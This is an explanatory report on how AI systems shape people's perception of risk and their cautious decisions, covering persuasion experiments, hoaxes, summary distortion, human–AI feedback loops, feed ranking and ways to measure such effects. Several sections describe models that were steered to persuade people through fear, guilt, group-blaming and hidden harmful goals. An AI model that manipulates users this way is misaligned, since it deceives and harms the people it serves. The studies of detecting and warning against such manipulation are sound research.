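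In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the British and American versions, the safe fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. The health task offered two invented supplements, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. The policy task covered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

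Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half the remaining distance. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus.

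The odds ratios below compare each kind of steering with the cards. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high, and 1 means no difference.

| Outcome and type of steering (95% interval) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened, explicit | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Belief strengthened, non-explicit | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
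| Belief flipped, explicit | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Belief flipped, non-explicit | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Petition or advice, explicit | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Petition or advice, non-explicit | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Money committed, explicit | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |
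| Money committed, non-explicit | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Part of this difference arose because the cards' own effectiveness varied by domain. Explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance, 56% in public policy and 59% in health, while the cards did so for 17%, 47% and 58%, respectively. The ratio of 4.76 in finance is large mainly because the finance cards were weak. Flipped beliefs are more convincing evidence of the model's effect in finance. After explicit steering, 65% of participants who had leaned against the promoted fund switched to it, the highest share of flipped beliefs in the three domains.

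Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a figure from one country is a poor estimate for another.

The study's tables, including those in its appendices, combine the results for steering towards the safe fund and towards the risky one, so they don't show whether the model moved people more easily in one direction. The supplement results are combined in the same way. The study's closest measure of caution is whether participants kept an extra bonus or staked some of it on the investment strategy they had chosen. The stake would double if the strategy did well and halve if it did badly. Of those who had read cards, 52% staked some of the bonus, compared with 62% after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering. Talking to the model therefore made people a little more willing to gamble, perhaps because it made them surer of their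 strategy.

### Did fear make the model less persuasive?

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity (how often the model used manipulative techniques) separately from efficacy (how often people changed their beliefs or actions). They used another language model to check the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It detected at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear were among the most common, along with appeals to guilt and attempts to blame or disparage a group.

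The study defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or making one up, so an accurate warning should not count. This distinction is hard for software to make. The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples of the eight techniques, but its labels matched human labels only 57% of the time on difficult ones. It also found techniques in 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where Gemini was instructed only to help the other party decide.

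People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs. Blaming a group, or making people doubt the information around them, was associated with more belief change. None of the techniques was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

This result doesn't show that fear makes a chatbot less persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned people to a type of steering, but the model's use of fear depended on what each person wrote. The model may have used fear when other arguments had failed.

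Suppose an AI system talks to 50 open-minded people and 50 stubborn ones, and uses fear on 10 of the open-minded people and 30 of the stubborn ones. Fear has no effect, so 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds with or without it. Then 12 of the 40 people exposed to fear change their minds (30%), compared with 28 of the other 60 (47%). Fear looks counterproductive only because the system used it mostly on stubborn people.

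The policy topics could create the same false impression. It is easier to write something frightening about terrorism and facial recognition than about high-speed rail, and people may hold firmer views on the more frightening subjects. The study also tested several techniques against several outcomes without correcting these correlations for the number of tests, so one or two could have arisen by chance.

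Fear may still have put people off. Several papers, including *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, describe the concern that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces the idea to 1953 research by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who found that people may respond to a frightening message by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or becoming hostile to whoever delivers it. Witte's model suggests another reason. One person can do very little about national policy, so a frightening message about it offers almost no efficacy. If that is the explanation, fear could work much better in a conversation about a medical test or a savings account, where the user can act immediately.

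The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering provides some evidence because it rests on random assignment. In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses containing a manipulative technique, but it flipped 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the eight techniques together seem to have added little to the effect of a one-sided conversation. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs (55% compared with 41%), but the researchers did not count techniques there, and only the non-explicit instructions are described as forbidding the model to make things up. To isolate the effect of fear, an experiment would have to give the model the same facts and goal in every conversation and randomly allow or forbid it to use fear.

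### A study in which emotional pressure seemed to work

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, came closer to that design by varying the wording themselves. Each of their 120 participants completed 12 tasks with AI responses that were either neutral or used one of four kinds of pressure. "Emotional urgency", which covered fear, scarcity and time pressure, scored 0.53 on the study's index of behavioural vulnerability, compared with 0.22 for neutral responses. Only appeals to authority scored higher, at 0.58.

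The index is a poor measure of compliance with the AI's suggestions because it is a weighted sum of compliance, a trust score and emotional reaction. A message can therefore raise the index by frightening people, even if it doesn't change their decisions. If the three parts counted equally, raising emotional reaction from 0.1 to 0.9 would add about 0.27 to the index. The whole difference in the index between emotional and neutral responses was 0.31. The paper doesn't give the actual weights or report compliance separately for each kind of pressure.

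The trust score is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as the change in a person's trust in AI and subtracts it from 1, so someone who became suspicious of the AI would seem to count as more vulnerable.

There are other reasons for caution. Asif and colleagues recruited participants through academic mailing lists and professional online communities, all of whom had used conversational AI before. The paper reports that the type of pressure explained 41% of the relevant variation in the index, but its test statistic implies about 19%. It also gives the correlation between manipulation intensity and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

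The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. DeepMind's study measured movement towards a particular option, while Asif and colleagues' study measured a mixture of movement, trust and feeling. Neither gives a usable estimate of how much fear adds to a chatbot's influence on decisions. The older research on fear appeals is still the better guide, and it suggests a modest effect that depends on whether people can do something about the threat.

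### Hoaxes that prompt precautions

Someone who wants to cause a disruptive precaution may be able to do it with a forged picture of a disaster, without any conversation. In December 2025, the BBC reported that a rail operator had stopped trains over a bridge in Lancaster, in northern England, after a picture that seemed to show the bridge badly damaged spread online following a small earthquake in the area. The picture appeared to be AI-generated. Inspectors found no damage, and the line reopened after about an hour and a half, with 32 services delayed.

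The rail staff acted reasonably. Suppose stopping the trains costs 50,000 and a train running onto a broken bridge would cost 50 million. Stopping the trains is then worthwhile if the chance that the bridge is broken is above 0.1%, so an engineer who is 99% sure that the picture is fake should still stop them and send someone to look. A hoax aimed at triggering a cheap precaution can therefore work without convincing anyone, as long as it leaves a little doubt.

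In May 2023, a probably AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. American share prices dipped slightly before the local fire department said there had been no explosion, and they quickly recovered. Traders may have been reacting to the picture or to other traders.

Other hoaxes target one person. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a caller had demanded a ransom while she heard what sounded like her teenage daughter sobbing. Her daughter was safe. DeStefano believed the caller had cloned the girl's voice with AI, though nobody has established how the caller produced the sound.

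A false report about a bank could do more damage, because withdrawing money is easy. A customer who has 20,000 above the deposit insurance limit, and values the time a transfer takes at 10, has reason to move the money once the chance of losing it exceeds 0.05%. Customers may have reason to withdraw even if they know the report is false. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a sound bank can fail if enough people expect others to withdraw, because it cannot turn all its loans into cash at once.

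The evidence that AI could start such a run comes from a survey. In February 2025, Reuters reported on a study by the British groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper. The groups used AI to create false posts saying that customers' money was not safe, then showed them to UK bank customers. A third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. These are intentions, which often don't lead to action, as the vaccination research suggests. The survey also couldn't reproduce what would happen next, such as a denial from the bank or a queue outside the branch.

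Bank customers have acted on false rumours spread without AI. In May 2019, people queued at Metro Bank branches in west London to empty their safe deposit boxes after false messages spread on WhatsApp that the bank was about to fail. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce and easier to vary, but it is not yet clear how much more convincing it makes them.

Forgery can also make people less careful. During a real flood, a fake video of an official calling off the evacuation could do far more harm than a false alarm. Repeated hoaxes might also lead people to dismiss genuine pictures of disasters.

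### Tools that warn users about manipulation

Two recent experiments tested whether software can protect people from a chatbot's manipulation as they talk to it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques at ten fixed points. The techniques included flattery, favouring a brand, and encouraging people to ignore risks to their health or privacy.

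Participants who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. In one case, the chatbot promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the participants who saw no warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

Three other versions did not produce a statistically significant reduction. When people had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0% of the recommendations. When the tool explained the techniques only before the conversation, people followed about 60%. The groups, with 30 people each, were too small to establish that dismissible warnings were better than the other versions.

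The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People may have reconsidered a choice because the warning interrupted them at the right moment, without agreeing that the chatbot was manipulating them.

The second experiment produced a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a label to see the wording and the hidden motive.

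On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the disclosures also found the advice more biased and were less inclined to act on it. Because no group saw only the initial notice, the experiment can't show how much the detailed labels contributed.

It also assumed perfect detection. The labels came from the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real tool would never have access to. When Smith and colleagues tried to have a language model identify the techniques from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was close to zero, though the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a working detector, which matched their script on about 80% of turns. But about a third of its warnings came at points where the script called for no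 manipulation, and it was not set up to detect the use of fear.

Manipulation through fear would probably be harder to detect than flattery, because the tone of a message doesn't show whether the danger is real. If a tool labelled correct advice to call an ambulance as emotional pressure, the user might delay the call. Neither experiment tested warnings on advice that was both frightening and correct.

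## How feeds, summaries and feedback loops magnify alarm

A message about a danger can become more alarming as people retell it, even if none of them wants to frighten anyone. Suppose a report on a chemical contains ten alarming facts and ten reassuring ones, and each person who retells it keeps 90% of the alarming facts but only 80% of the reassuring ones. After one retelling, nine alarming facts and eight reassuring ones remain, a difference few listeners would notice. After ten retellings, an average of about 3.5 alarming facts and 1.1 reassuring ones remain, so roughly three quarters of the remaining facts are alarming. If the percentages were swapped, the same report would end up making the chemical sound safe. AI systems now do some of this retelling, and they also choose much of what people see.

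### Stations and ripples

Kasperson and colleagues' 1988 social amplification of risk framework describes news of a danger as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, officials and friends. Each station selects part of the signal, strengthens or weakens it, and adds an interpretation. People's reactions then have further effects, which ripple out from the victims to their town, an industry or a whole country.

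In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the radiation killed four people. About 112,000 people then went for contamination checks, which found 249 cases. Buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided the region's products. News outlets can also play down a danger. Radon gas in homes causes an estimated 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States but rarely makes the news.

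Critics object that the framework describes more than it predicts. It lists things that could strengthen or weaken a signal but not how much each one matters, so it can explain either panic or indifference after the event. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier noted in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) that researchers had also done little to test it. Arie Rip (1988) worried that the idea of amplification would lead researchers to study exaggerated fears and overlook neglected dangers.

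### Availability cascades

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that the more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind and the more likely the danger seems, which leads to more talk. People who know little about the subject take other people's concern as evidence. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous.

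Suppose residents initially see a 50% chance that a waste site is dangerous, and each has one piece of private evidence with a two-in-three chance of being right. If the first two residents say the site is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence points to safety, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. The opinions of a hundred worried residents may then depend on only two pieces of evidence.

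There is a one in nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two residents both have misleading evidence, which would start a false alarm if the site is safe or false reassurance if it is dangerous. An AI summary of residents' comments would greatly overstate the evidence if it treated a hundred worried people as a hundred independent witnesses.

### When people retell a risk

Moussaïd and colleagues studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical then common in soap and toothpaste. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles that took different views of the chemical. They then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

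Most of the information disappeared. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Of these, 13 reached the next conversation and 3, all distorted, reached the last. The chains also came to focus on different subjects, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the curves the researchers fitted, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

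To model how a message changes its listener's opinion, Moussaïd and colleagues used the formula

new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (message − old opinion).

Opinions run from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous). "Message" is the negative share of a message's positive and negative statements, and *s* is the fraction of the gap between opinion and message that the listener closes. At the estimated *s* of 0.45, someone at 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58.

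That estimate is weaker than it looks. The researchers found a correlation of 0.55 between each person's change of opinion and the gap between the message and the person's old opinion. But both quantities subtract the old opinion, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if the old opinion, new opinion and message were unrelated, provided they had equal spread. The old opinion was also about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, because participants knew almost nothing about triclosan. Earlier studies of advice put *s* between 0.3 and 0.5, so the estimate is still plausible.

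In computer simulations based on the formula, a balanced message gradually became alarming as a worried group passed it along, and reassuring as an unworried group did. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a follow-up that used the same articles, found less amplification when people were under stress.

More alarm can be justified. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration banned triclosan from consumer antibacterial soaps because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or that it worked better than plain soap and water.

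### When language models retell a story

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarize each story and then to summarize its own summary, for three steps in all. They ran this chain five times for each experiment.

One text was a consumer report on a running shoe that contained threats (the strap could cause sprained ankles), milder negatives (the fabric might smell) and neutral facts. The share of statements ChatGPT kept was about 52 percentage points higher for threats than for the others, but only 7 points higher for milder negatives than for neutral facts. In a separate story about a trip to Australia, the share was about 12 points higher for negative events than for positive ones. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous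 details negatively, for example by turning a man who "takes" an old woman's bag into a thief.

Most of the change happened in the first step, so a single summary is enough to produce the effect. But keeping the threats may have been good summarising, because the shoe report was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the shoes, and a warning about sprained ankles is more useful to him than a remark about smell.

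A later study, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found that emotions stayed stable in retellings by both people and ChatGPT. Its 1,068 human raters judged whole retellings, including new material, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived. A model could therefore keep the frightening details but add enough other material to leave the overall tone unchanged.

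Newer evidence suggests that models can also remove alarm. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 steps using Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking the model at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The emotional intensity of one post about changing jobs fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale. In another test, a different language model classified posts by their main emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts still counted as anxious, but when the researchers asked for a final version for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%. Most of the rest then counted as hopeful.

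None of these posts concerned a physical danger, so it is uncertain whether a model would do the same to a flood warning. If it did, it could make people less careful.

Retelling can also remove the reasons for doubt. A news article in the same study kept about 9 of its 26 tracked details, which included figures, quotations and hedges. Human readers rated a cautiously worded text about artificial sweeteners as more credible after the chain of retellings (4.42 on a 7-point scale) than in its original form (3.78). Readers of a retold text about a controversial campus speaker rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 compared with 4.00 on a 5-point scale), but they were no less willing to let the speaker come. They may have perceived more risk, but not enough to change anyone's decision, or the retold text may have left them with fewer other things to consider.

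### What a single summary changes

Most people read a summary made directly from the source, rather than one that has been re-summarised many times. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on summarising 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. The summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

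All four models turned negative news interviews neutral more often than they turned neutral ones negative, so the changes did not mainly add alarm. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 13.1% of the interview summaries turned a negative source neutral, and between 7.3% and 8.6% turned a neutral source negative. Another language model classified the sentiment, so some of these changes are probably classification errors.

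Summaries can also add an interpretation without changing a fact. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. For one article, a human wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A system instead described a "growing scandal".

Pastorino and Moosavi counted a summary as framed if its wording or emphasis favoured one interpretation. They estimate that people framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models framed summaries more often than people did in both areas. The measure does not distinguish alarming frames from reassuring ones, and the models are several years old.

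Models may also make people's writing more emotional, both positively and negatively. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models revised people's essays, positive language rose by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The evidence on summaries and revisions shows that models often change the tone of a text but don't generally make it more alarming.

### AI trained on slightly biased judgments

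A model can also learn a slight bias from people and then expose them to a larger one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

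The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers. In a parallel experiment, they showed the answers to new people instead of a model. A final group first judged faces alone. In each of 300 further trials, they gave their own answer and then saw one from the model or from another person.

| "More sad" answers | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
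| Model or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Final group, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Final group, while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

With AI, the figure for the final group rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People gave these answers before seeing the model's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

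The model exaggerated the bias because its training labels were unreliable. A model trained to match people's answers does best by giving the more common answer whenever the picture is a poor guide to what they answered. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was 3 points. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because that matched 53% of the labels and the pictures didn't help predict them. The first group's answers, about 63% accurate, fell between these extremes.

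People also changed their answer more often when the AI disagreed with them (33% of the time) than when another person did (11%). When they saw other people's answers labeled as an AI's, they changed their own 32% of the time, so the label accounted for much of the difference.

Nobody has shown the same loop with judgments of danger, but the mechanism could apply there too. A triage model trained on nurses' hurried and slightly overcautious ratings might recommend urgent care far too often, and one trained on slightly complacent ratings might miss emergencies. Training on patients' later outcomes instead would avoid copying the nurses' bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained their model on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had a bias of only 1 point.

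Accurate AI also improved people's own judgment. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally large relative to each starting point.

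The face experiment completed the loop only once, because the researchers did not train a new model on the final group's answers. More rounds would not necessarily increase the bias. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers gave language models traits such as misanthropy or mystical optimism, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. The traits usually faded or stayed the same. They grew reliably only when the training used preferences between answers and each round continued from the last model instead of starting afresh. These experiments had no people in the loop, so they can't rule out growth when people and models influence each other.

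### Ranking by predicted engagement

Social media feeds affect perceived risk in a different way, by choosing which messages people see. A typical ranking algorithm predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post and calculates a score such as

score = *w₁* × *P*(like) + *w₂* × *P*(reply) + …

where *P* is the predicted probability of each response and *w* is the weight the platform gives it. In weights that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. Suppose a calm post about a new virus has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while an alarming one has chances of 3% and 1%. The calm post scores 0.052 and the alarming one 0.150, so the alarming post ranks higher even though fewer people like it.

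*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. The engagement ranking selected more emotionally charged posts, and more posts hostile to the other political side, than either alternative. This is only indirect evidence that ranking exposes people to more posts about threats, because a hostile post does not necessarily warn of danger.

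A post's position in a feed also affects how much attention it gets. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people used a simulated Reddit feed. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would engage with it by about 40%, but did not change how trustworthy it seemed. A feed can therefore draw more attention to an example of a danger without making people more inclined to believe the post.

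Effects on lasting attitudes have been small or absent. In earlier experiments with Meta, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected political polarization. But in a ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts down the feed, which reduced hostility towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

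In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test, changing the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. They analysed 9,386 people, including a control group with ordinary feeds. Five alternative algorithms promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

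Participants' estimates of support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to perceived risk, did not change either. But the browser extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Participants also had years of experience with the two parties. Their views of an unfamiliar danger, such as a new chemical, might be easier to change, but these experiments did not test that.

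### Alarming headlines about AI

If people can pay attention to only so many dangers, a feed full of warnings about one could make them careless about others. Some critics make this argument about warnings of human extinction from AI, which they say distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three University of Zurich experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing would be similar in each group.

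Participants who saw the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. On a 5-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a 10-point version of the question, the difference was 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant after correction. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.051), and there was no such fall in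 the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people in every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

The results suggest that an alarming message has a fairly specific effect on perceived risk. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports a separate experiment on AI health advice, in which messages that stressed risks rather than benefits also raised the perceived risk of the technology they described. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for months, when editors and ranking algorithms could give one danger so much space that people hardly hear about another.

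## Measuring the influence of an AI system on cautious decisions

The headline experiments measured what people believed about a danger, the Kentucky bail study measured what judges did, and the Saudi sepsis trial measured how many patients died. A hospital that wants to know whether its software makes staff too cautious or not cautious enough needs all three measurements for the same system, and it needs to know why decisions changed.

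In a hypothetical hospital, software estimates each patient's chance of deteriorating overnight, and staff decide whether to move the patient to a ward with closer monitoring. Staff move 40% of the patients they consider without the software and 55% with it. Suppose that 40% of these patients would deteriorate on an ordinary ward and that closer monitoring always prevents it.

### Changes in perceived risk

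The obvious way to measure perceived probability is to ask staff for a number. Estimates are well calibrated if about 30% of the patients rated at 30% would deteriorate, about 60% of those rated at 60%, and so on. At the invented hospital, 40% of the patients would deteriorate. The average estimate is 30% without the software and 34% with it, so the software makes staff more worried and their average estimate more accurate.

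Good calibration is not enough, because someone who answered "40%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated and no help at all. The Brier score also rewards telling patients apart. It is the average of

(estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A nurse who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 50%. She therefore has no reason to exaggerate, which is why Green and Chen used this score to set their participants' bonuses. Statisticians call a measure with this property "proper". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures partly on this basis, and lists a calibration plot among the few results that every study should report.

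An average change can hide large differences between people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system recommended "over 21" or "under 21" for images in about 60,000 judgments. People whose estimates already agreed strongly with the recommendation hardly changed them, while people whose estimates it contradicted changed them much more. A study should therefore report changes separately for people who started out worried and people who did not.

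Perceived severity needs its own question, because it can change while perceived probability stays the same. Staff could rate an overnight deterioration from 0 (no lasting effect) to 100 (death), with example cases described in between so that everyone uses the scale similarly.

### Separating estimates from weight on risk

A decision curve shows how often people intervene at each level of perceived risk. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve, as Green and Chen did, but three levels are enough to show the method.

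| Perceived risk | Share of patients, no software | Share of patients, software | Moved, no software | Moved, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 45% | 70% | 80% |

Without the software, staff move 40% of patients (0.35 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.35 × 70%). The same calculation with the software's columns gives 55%.

Now combine the new estimates with the old curve. If staff had the software's estimates but decided as they used to, they would move 0.25 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.45 × 70% = 46%. Changed estimates therefore account for 6 of the 15 extra points, and a greater weight on risk accounts for the other 9. In general, if *f*(*r*) is the share of cases with perceived risk *r*, *g*(*r*) is the share of those in which staff intervene, and 0 and 1 stand for without and with the software,

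total change = Σ [*f₁*(*r*) − *f₀*(*r*)] × *g₀*(*r*) + Σ *f₁*(*r*) × [*g₁*(*r*) − *g₀*(*r*)].

The first sum is the part due to estimates, and the second is the part due to the weight given to risk. Green and Chen made the same comparison in their simulations.

The order of the calculation changes the split slightly. Putting the old estimates through the new curve gives 48.6%, so 8.6 points would be due to weight on risk and 6.4 to estimates. A study should report both versions, with margins of error.

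The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The patients are comparable with and without the software, which random assignment makes likely.
- The recorded estimates match what the deciding staff believed. This was the weak point of Green and Chen's experiment, which took the estimates from other people.
- The old curve covers the new estimates. If staff never rated anyone at 90% until the software arrived, their old decisions don't show what they would have done at 90%.
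- Nothing else changed. The 9 points include every change that probability estimates cannot explain, so they would also include a rise in perceived severity, fear of blame, or simple deference to the software.

To look for deference, a hospital could give staff test cases in which an AI system's risk flag contradicts the patient's file, and ask them to rate the severity of each case. Someone who follows the flag while still rating the patient as low risk is deferring to the system or protecting themselves from blame.

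A curve also means little if people decide differently each time they see the same case. Sun and colleagues checked this for language models by grouping decisions made at similar levels of perceived danger and counting how often each model made its most common choice. In the triage task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time and Grok 4 only 66% of the time, so Grok 4's curve for that task describes its behaviour much less closely.

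### Readiness to intervene

If staff intervene more often, they may have become better at spotting patients in danger, or just more willing to move any patient. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. The invented hospital's decisions per 1,000 patients are as follows:

| Patients | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate, moved | 280 | 340 |
| Would deteriorate, not moved | 120 | 60 |
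| Would stay stable, moved | 120 | 210 |
| Would stay stable, not moved | 480 | 390 |

The hit rate *H*, the share of endangered patients whom staff move, rises from 70% to 85%. The false-alarm rate *F*, the share of stable patients whom staff move, rises from 20% to 35%. Let *z* convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

ability to tell cases apart: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

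criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive criterion (*c*) means reluctance to intervene, and a negative one means readiness. At the hospital, *d′* barely changes, from 1.37 to 1.42, while *c* falls from 0.16 to −0.33. The software has mainly made staff more willing to move patients, whether or not the patients need to be moved.

A lower criterion is not a mistake if a missed deterioration is much worse than an unnecessary move. It can also result from higher risk estimates, a greater weight on risk, or both, and the criterion alone doesn't distinguish between them, so it complements the decision curve but can't replace it.

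### Whether the change did any good

Net benefit puts missed dangers and unnecessary precautions on one scale. It comes from decision-curve analysis, which despite its name has nothing to do with the fitted curve above. If staff correctly move *TP* patients out of *n* and needlessly move *FP*, and the decision threshold is *t*,

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The weight *t*/(1 − *t*) follows from the threshold model. When the threshold *t* is *C*/*L*, a needless precaution wastes *C* and a useful one saves *L* − *C*, and *C*/(*L* − *C*) equals *t*/(1 − *t*). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers missing a cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

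For the invented hospital, net benefit per 1,000 patients depends on the threshold as follows.

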